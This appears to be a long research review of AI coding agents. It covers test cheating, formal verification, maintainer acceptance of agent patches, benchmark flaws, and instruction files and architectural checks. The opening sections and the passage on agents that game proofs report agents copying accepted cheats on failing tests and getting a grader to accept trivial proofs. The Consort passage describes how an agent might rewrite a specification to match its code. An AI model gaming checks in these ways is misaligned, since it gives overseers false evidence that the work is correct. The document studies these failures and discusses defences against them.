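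Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the file still cheated. Agents can still see code that passes the test in a rejected cheat, so it seems sensible to remove the cheat from shared records as well as mark it as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates helped, but much less once the system had approved a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the file marked it as accepted.

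The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels showing which code the system had accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one cheated 2% of the time. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

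The 94% also does not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Many of the follow-up experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, which was unusually easy to influence. Seeing one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. It is not safe to rank companies by these results either. In another experiment Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

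*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in a more ordinary setting, with one agent, a small repository and a failing test. In some runs, the repository already contained a cheat that its history marked as approved. Across 200 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, no agent copied it. In the 80 runs that started with the old cheat in the code, no agent removed it either.

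Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts rather than from old code. The choice of models could explain the result just as well, since the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments didn't copy cheats even from an explicitly approved record. Running Mawer's test with gpt-5.6-luna would help separate the two explanations.

In all three studies, agents face a test they can't pass without cheating. The studies show how agents respond to such tests, but not how often real projects contain them or how often agents cheat on sound tests.

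### What formal verification adds

A test checks a program on particular inputs. In formal verification, a machine checks a proof that the program meets a stated property on every input the property covers. The test above tried three order totals, but a proof could cover every order total.

A person or a model has to supply a precise description of the program, the property, and a proof that the description implies the property. A proof checker then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing the proof is an ideal job for language models, because it does no harm if they make things up, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

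Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument, verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code. Proofcraft (2026), a company that is still developing seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had proved that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops applications from learning information without authorisation. The proof relies on a published list of assumptions.

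Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this cost has fallen greatly. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries. They started with existing fuzz tests, which feed many generated inputs into one entry point of a library and watch for crashes. They turned each fuzz test into a property that had to hold for every input up to a size limit, and Claude wrote a proof for the Rocq proof checker. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

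The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. That gives some idea of how much less effort proofs now take, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does what its specification requires. The proofs for the libraries establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An image library could meet that requirement and still produce the wrong output, such as by decoding every picture upside down.

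The proofs have other bounds too:

- They cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do.
- They cover inputs under 64 MB.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a single thread and all their code in one file.
- They assume a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux.

Most desktop computers and servers run x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 Linux program. Anthropic has also proved more than the absence of crashes in some cases. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, follows the published description of its format.

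### Valid proofs of the wrong property

The agent that misread the delivery rule could also have verified its function. In Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, the function and its proof might look like this:

```
def deliveryFee (total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total > 50 then 0 else 5

theorem fee_is_correct (total : Nat) :
    deliveryFee total = (if total > 50 then 0 else 5) := rfl
```

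The theorem is true of every possible order, and Lean accepts the proof. But a customer who spends exactly €50 still pays for delivery, because the theorem contains the same misreading. If the shop had asked for a proof that every order of at least €50 ships free, the agent could not have produced one, since an order of exactly €50 is a counterexample, and the failed proof would have exposed the mistake.

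The error is harder to see when it lies in an assumption. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment with the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A model that translates mathematics into Lean wrote the statement with x as a natural number. But 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9, so no natural number gives 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

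Mismatches like this are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. The translations compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

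Starting from existing tests, as Anthropic did, reduces the risk that a model will invent a convenient property, but it also carries over any weakness in the tests. If a fuzz test never reaches some part of a library, a proof based on it will leave that part out too. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, the Google project that includes Anthropic's 123 libraries, and submitted 53 fixes, of which 45 had been verified or merged by the end of April.

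#### When the model differs from the program

A proof may also be about an inaccurate description of the program. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's code, it wrote essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

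One answer is to derive the description mechanically, or to work on the compiled program itself, as Anthropic and Leip did. Working on the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler. Another answer is to test the description against the real software. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how standard Python behaves. To check whether the interpreter matched standard Python in practice, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so differences were all known edge cases.

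#### Faults outside the proof

A case from April 2026 shows both how much verification can achieve and where it stops. Ten agents had built and verified lean-zip, a library for compressing files. One of its main theorems has this form:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data     for any data under 1 GB
```

This theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged. It covers only data that the library itself compressed, so it guarantees nothing about damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. Other proofs in lean-zip deal with the compression format and checksums.

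*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack the lean-zip library without telling it that anyone had verified the code. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, an excellent result for a program of this kind. It did find two bugs. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs and could run out of memory when a file gave a false size. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run and that every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

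#### Agents that game the proof

Agents can exploit the gap between a property and its intended meaning, just as they can game a test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical conjectures, with an automated grader checking their proofs. Some agents got the grader to accept proofs of trivial statements in place of the conjectures. One agent recorded this in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for later runs. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for useful techniques found fraudulent proofs, much as Vaid's agents found accepted cheats in the team file.

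A team can guard against this by keeping the property, and every definition it depends on, in files that the agent cannot edit. Somebody also has to read the property and decide whether it is the right one. That takes far less time than reading the proof, and often needs different knowledge. The delivery fee property is one line, and a shop assistant could point out that it should begin at €50.

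## Would a maintainer accept code that passes the tests?

Maintainers would often reject code that passes the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the main study of this question in March 2026. It estimated that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the agent-written pull requests that had passed a benchmark's tests. The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Tests also sometimes reject correct code.

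### METR's study

The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a real issue that the project later fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Held-out tests then check whether the agent has solved the problem and whether the rest of the software still works.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave the main reason.

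Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline for the agents:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ acceptance rate for merged human patches

If maintainers accept an agent's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%, meaning they accept its work half as often as human code that had already been merged. Test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

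On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. This gap ranged across the three projects from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

The baseline acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. With a baseline of 55%, the agent in the example would have an adjusted rate of 62% instead of 50%. But the average gap would still be about 16 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

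#### Reasons for rejection

Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the reported issue even though they passed its tests.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed even more tests, but its acceptance rate hardly rose because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

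Maintainers' strictness about small details doesn't explain the gap. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the agents' success rate was still roughly half their pass rate on the tests.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if it meant a maintainer would accept the code. These figures are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

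The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

#### What the study leaves out

Each agent had one attempt and received no comments from the maintainers. A human contributor normally revises a pull request after review, and the merged human patches had already been through that process. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions, a linter with the project's rules or a single round of comments might have prevented many of the rejections, but the study tested none of these.

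The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, so they could not see test or linter results, although METR told them the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They may have recognised some of the human patches. Other choices favoured the agents. METR deleted stray debugging files and asked reviewers not to object to missing tests. The problems were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines.

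### How FrontierCode grades a change

Having maintainers review every patch is too slow for comparing dozens of models. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns maintainers' standards into automated checks. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them.

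More than 20 maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. An agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines for tests, linting and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

| What FrontierCode grades | How |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Runs held-out tests on the changed code |
| Existing features, build and style | Runs the project's own commands, such as its build and linter |
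| The agent's tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files the agent may change and by how much |
| Conventions, design and readability | A language model reviews the change against written criteria |

Running the agent's tests on the old code as well as the new can expose tests that verify nothing, when they pass on both. But a test that calls a new function will fail on the old code even if it verifies nothing, because the function does not exist there yet.

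For each task, the maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, meaning that failing any one would prevent a merge. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets. Suppose one patch clears every blocker but loses a fifth of its marks for poor readability, while another is perfect except that it fails a blocker by editing a file it should have left alone. They score 80% and 0%, so the average is 40% even though half the patches are fit to merge. A model's score can therefore be lower than the share of its patches that clear every blocker, but never higher.

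Lu and colleagues give an example of a blocker that no ordinary test would detect. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. With shortened messages, the maintainer wants the first version below, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for old files.\n";

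LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for errors. If someone later changes the function to write to a file, the second version will send half of the message to the file and the other half to the screen.

A team can use some of these checks as gates in its own harness. Running new tests against the old code doesn't need a language model, and neither does limiting which files may change. A file limit would stop some of the unrelated refactoring that Spotify used a second model to catch.

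#### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), announced in October, introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the prompt. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

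Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, though Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort. Given the scoring method, Fable must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

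At its maximum computation setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the cheaper setting that produced its best result.

These scores cannot show how much models have improved since the first FrontierCode, because the tasks and criteria are different. Outsiders also cannot easily check the grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not train on them. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on an earlier version, takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard.

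### When tests reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem was to make an existing tool that draws diagrams of Python code read type hints. The project's own fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the tests could start.

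In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, one project fixed three faults in a mathematical function with a single pull request. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

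This affects METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked the assumption on 31 such patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. But METR did not choose these patches at random. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than this check suggests, the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions is smaller than 24 points.

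Models can sometimes pass a flawed test because they have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. To prevent a similar shortcut, FrontierCode 1.1 gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI.

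After the audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. Engineers considered incomplete tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure was 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

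The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and models may have guessed or remembered what the stricter tests required.

FrontierCode tries to avoid rejecting good code by having a language model adapt the tests to each solution. In the diagram example, the model could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the agent had chosen. But a model that changes too much could hide a real fault. Maintainers also test their own checks by trying to write a valid solution that the checks reject and an incorrect one that they accept. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they say in one place that this figure covers all errors and in another that it covers only bad code that passes.

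### What a merge decision measures

A merge decision shows whether a particular maintainer would take responsibility for a change under the project's current standards. That judgment includes readability, scope and fit with the existing code, which tests mostly don't measure. But the maintainer can only guess how much trouble the change will cause later, and can miss faults already in it. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, partly because Cognition found edge cases that the merged version handled badly. In one project, an agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

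Maintainers also disagree about what is good enough. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the patches that their own projects had merged, although they rated most human patches as nearly ready. Their standards may have changed since the patches were merged, or different people may have made the original decisions. We can't tell which from the study. Only scikit-learn had two reviewers, and METR split its patches between them, so they never judged the same patch.

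FrontierCode settles such disagreements in advance by letting one maintainer set the criteria for each task, subject to review by others. This makes the grading more consistent, but the result can depend heavily on a single choice. Another maintainer might reasonably treat the split warning message as a style issue rather than a blocker. If the patch had no other faults, it would then score almost full marks instead of zero.

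A team judging its agents by acceptance rate could first have two maintainers separately review the same sample of pull requests. If the maintainers disagree on a fifth of the sample, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents may depend more on who reviewed the work than on which agent wrote it.

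## How can engineering judgement be written down for an agent?

Maintainers often apply standards that aren't written down in any project file. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. A developer fixed a bug that produced duplicate results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed the tests and the project accepted it, but later removed it because it failed with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()` and passed every test. The issue didn't include the objections to `distinct()` that had been raised in review discussions.

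A team can give agents this kind of knowledge in several forms, which differ in how strictly they constrain the agent and how much upkeep they need.

### One rule in four forms

One example of an engineering judgement is that the user interface must not query the database directly. In a web shop, the page that lists a customer's orders could query the database itself or call an order service, a part of the program that handles all queries about orders and checks that the customer may see the result. If ten pages run their own queries, renaming one database column means editing ten pages, and any of them may lack the permission check. But a page with its own query looks the same to the customer and can pass the same tests.

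If an agent writes such a page, a reviewer may notice and ask it to use the order service. The agent fixes that page but starts its next session with no memory of the comment, so a reviewer has to spot the same fault again.

A line in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, reaches the agent at the start of every session. It might say, "Code in `ui/` must not import from `db/`. Use `services/`." The line is a guide, so it cannot stop a violation.

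A structural test checks how the parts of a program depend on each other, rather than what the program does. This one reads the import statements, in which a file declares that it uses code from elsewhere:

```
def test_ui_does_not_import_database():
    for file in python_files("ui"):
        assert "db" not in imported_packages(file), file
```

If the test is a gate, no page that imports from `db` can merge, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

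A linter can apply the same rule while the agent is editing and explain the repair:

```
ui/orders_page.py:12  ui must not import db
Fix: call OrderService. If no method fits, add one in services/orders.py.
```

The linter enforces no more than the structural test, but the agent gets the result sooner.

| Form | What it enforces | Cost of keeping it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review comment | One correction in one pull request | A reviewer's attention each time the fault recurs |
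| Line in an instruction file | Nothing, though it influences every session | Context in every session, and edits when the code moves |
| Structural test | No forbidden imports in merged code, if the test is a gate | Updates to folder names and permitted exceptions |
| Linter error with a repair | The same, with earlier feedback | The same, plus advice that must stay correct |

If someone renames `OrderService` and forgets the linter message, the linter will direct every agent to code that no longer exists.

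Both automated checks also have a loophole. An agent could move the query into a new file in `utils/` and import that file from the page. The page then imports `utils`, `utils` imports `db`, and neither import breaks the rule. Forbidding every indirect path from `ui` to `db` would not work, because the approved route through `services` is indirect too. To close the loophole, the team has to decide which packages each package in the program may import.

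### OpenAI's agent-written product

A team at OpenAI did this for an entire product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. The engineers described tasks and designed the harness, but wrote no code by hand. The repository was empty in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, and the team, which started with three engineers and later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. To read every line once, three people would each have had to read about 3,000 lines per working day.

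Each business area of the product, such as its settings, has the same six layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Code may depend on other layers only in one direction and along permitted routes. Functions that every layer needs, such as login and feature switches, enter through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests reject any other dependency, and should also catch a detour like the one through `utils/`. Lopopolo says that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

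The team's rules set limits and let the agent decide the rest. For example, code must check the structure of data where it enters the system, but the agent can choose which library to use.

#### Why the single instruction file failed

The team first tried putting its guidance into one big AGENTS.md, which Lopopolo says failed for several reasons. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code. It emphasized so many rules that none stood out, and agents copied nearby code instead. People stopped maintaining it, so outdated rules piled up, and agents could not tell them from current ones. Software also could not easily check a single long text for gaps and outdated passages.

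The replacement is about 100 lines long and works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of design documents, product specifications, a description of the database and a list of known technical debt. For complex changes, the repository also stores a plan with a log of progress and decisions, so an agent in a later session can find the reasons behind the code. Linters check that the documents are current and link to each other. A scheduled agent looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

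In this system, a judgement can pass through all four forms. The team turns review comments and bug reports into changes to the documentation. If agents still break a documented rule, the team turns it into a check. Codex also writes the linters, with error messages that explain how to fix the problem.

#### Replacing the Friday clean-up

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, so it can repeat a clumsy helper function many times. The engineers used to spend every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo says this did not scale. The agents' output kept growing, and a bad pattern introduced on Monday could spread for several days before the next clean-up.

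The team replaced the Fridays with a set of written principles and scheduled Codex tasks that apply them. One principle is to prefer shared utility packages to helpers written for a single place. Another is not to guess at the structure of data. The tasks look for deviations, update quality grades for each part of the product and open small refactoring pull requests. Most take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

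Human review is optional for every pull request, not just these. Agents review each other's work and often merge their own. Few checks block a merge, and when a test is unreliable, the team often just reruns it. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes are quick to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work, but grants that this approach would be irresponsible in a team with lower output.

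#### How much the account can show

This is one company's account of its own product. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand, or with agents but without fixed layers, for comparison. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

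Böckeler also finds no explanation of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. Lopopolo describes agents that operate the application in a browser and record videos of a bug before and after the fix, but gives no defect rates. The harness took five months to build, and Böckeler doubts that adding one to an old, inconsistent codebase would always be worth the effort. Lopopolo says the team does not know how coherent the architecture will remain over the years.

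### Controlled tests of instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files. It tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite come from well-known projects without such files, so the agents generated their own. The 138 problems in CtxBench come from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files.

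| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated by a model | CtxBench | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | CtxBench | +2.4 points | About +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

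The agents did act on the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Agents given an overview of the repository took just as long to reach a file that needed changing. OpenAI's short map may still help, because it points to design decisions that an agent could not find by searching the code.

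In a smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for a total of 288 runs. With the developers' file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The near misses Khatri examined are more informative. In one, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code tried again after a failure instead. The agent was not missing any fact about the repository that a file could have supplied.

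One file did save time. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it in a post hoc analysis.

Both experiments count a task as solved if its tests pass. A page can pass them while breaking a rule against querying the database directly, so these success rates don't show whether instruction files help agents follow such rules. A study has to measure how often agents follow the rules to find that out.

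#### Does a longer file weaken its rules?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured compliance with a deliberately trivial rule that every new or changed function had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Across 1,650 sessions with Claude models, no agent wrote the comment without the instruction. With it, compliance in the main experiment was 60.0% for a file of 25 lines, 67.7% for 250 lines and 64.0% for 500 lines. File length had no significant effect, and the rule's position in the file made no detectable difference.

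This is evidence against OpenAI's explanation that a large file makes an agent miss some of the file's rules, at least up to 500 lines. But OpenAI's file may have been longer, and its rules were harder to follow than an instruction to add a comment. Rules can also become outdated and be difficult to check, however well the agent reads them.

The task affected compliance much more than the file did. Compliance was 71.3% when agents built a new dashboard and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session. McMillan had not planned to test for this decline, and the pattern varied between tasks. But it suggests an advantage of linters, which check every function equally strictly.

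### Do agents obey architectural rules?

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) collected 184 rules about imports from the instruction files of 115 open-source projects and looked for violations in 7,480 later commits to the code those rules covered. Only 14 commits added a confirmed violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% for the others, but 14 cases are too few to tell whether agents break the rules more often.

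Yu and colleagues found far more violations of subtler rules. They extracted design constraints from old review discussions in six projects and linked 1,787 of them to 495 issues. Language models then judged whether agents' patches complied. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every applicable constraint in 50.2% of its patches and violated at least one in 37.2%. No constraint applied to the rest. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it complied.

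When Yu and colleagues gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked for a revision, Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell to 30.8%, so knowing the rules prevented only some violations. The revisions also lowered test results for every model except GPT-5. The models date from 2025, and the judges agreed with human experts about 81% of the time.

The two studies differ so much partly because there was probably no reason to break the import rule in most of the commits that Ghimire and Damian sampled. Reviewers may also have caught violations before they reached the project's history. And "do not import X" is much easier to follow than one of Yu and colleagues' constraints, which specified the exceptions a locking function should catch.

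Models are also more likely to break a rule that goes against their usual choices. In the short coding tasks of *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models broke a rule about the architectural pattern 0.4% of the time and rules against their usual styling or method 8% to 10% of the time.

Structural requirements can make the task harder. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents write server software with the same external behaviour but increasingly strict requirements for its internal structure, such as a particular architecture and database. According to Ghimire and Damian's summary, the share of tests the agents passed fell by an average of 27 points. A team that adds rules may therefore also need better tests.

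#### Turning prose into checks

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested whether software can automatically turn an instruction file into checks. One of Sharma's examples, which is almost the shop's rule, is that the user interface layer must not import from the database layer. A model converts each instruction into a short program that examines the code, the import structure or the agent's shell commands. The harness returns any violations to the agent, for up to five rounds.

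| What the agent received | Patches without violations | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and generated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

No architectural violations remained in the patches that went through the checks. But this measure favours Sharma's method, because the same checks guided the agent and determined which patches had no violations. People reviewed a sample of the checks' findings in existing code and judged 83% to be correct. The gain in solved tasks is more independent evidence because it was measured with the benchmark's own tests. The second model's comments did not produce that gain in the same number of rounds.

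Sharma's system reads ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a block on three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the author had only one folder in mind. The developer then has to make the instruction more precise or add an exception. Someone has to read the generated checks, because an agent will treat a wrong one as a rule.

### Rules that are out of date or conflict

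In Ghimire and Damian's sample, existing code already broke 33 of the 184 import rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken. Many described an architecture that the team wanted but did not have. One file banned a data format library from business code that already imported it in 107 places. An agent working there reads the rule in its instructions but sees 107 counterexamples in the code. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and listing the current exceptions.

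A structural test can do the same. If 40 of the shop's pages already query the database, the new test will fail at once and block unrelated work. The team can record those 40 pages as exceptions, let the test fail only for pages outside the list, and remove each page from the list once it is fixed. The list also shows whether the old code is improving. In another project that Ghimire and Damian studied, violations of a rule against an interface library fell from 132 to 74, but the number of imports of the data format library stayed at 107.

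File and folder locations in instruction files stay accurate more often. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of them are wrong. When code moved, people or agents corrected 61% of the outdated locations, mostly in the same commit. A small error rate can still affect many projects, and *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

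Outdated specifications can do more harm, because agents build from them. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game project whose combat specification still named data fields that the developers had replaced. The agent connected the damage calculation to the old fields, and the code looked correct until someone tested it. The project now uses a script that warns the agent when code has changed but the matching specification has not.

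*Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for agents that work from specifications, argues that an agent under pressure to pass its checks may change the specification to match whatever it built. It proposes freezing the specification for each piece of work. OpenAI's documentation agent carries a similar risk, since it could rewrite a rule to match code that breaks it. The agent should correct a document that gives the wrong folder for the order service, but if a document prohibits database queries from pages and a page contains one, the page needs correcting.

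Old rules also accumulate. Developers rarely delete them, according to *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), as cited by Ghimire and Damian. Adding rules may not address the main problem, either. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer recorded 118 agent failures, mostly over six weeks. Only four were violations of a written rule, and in 20 the agent had stated a wrong fact.

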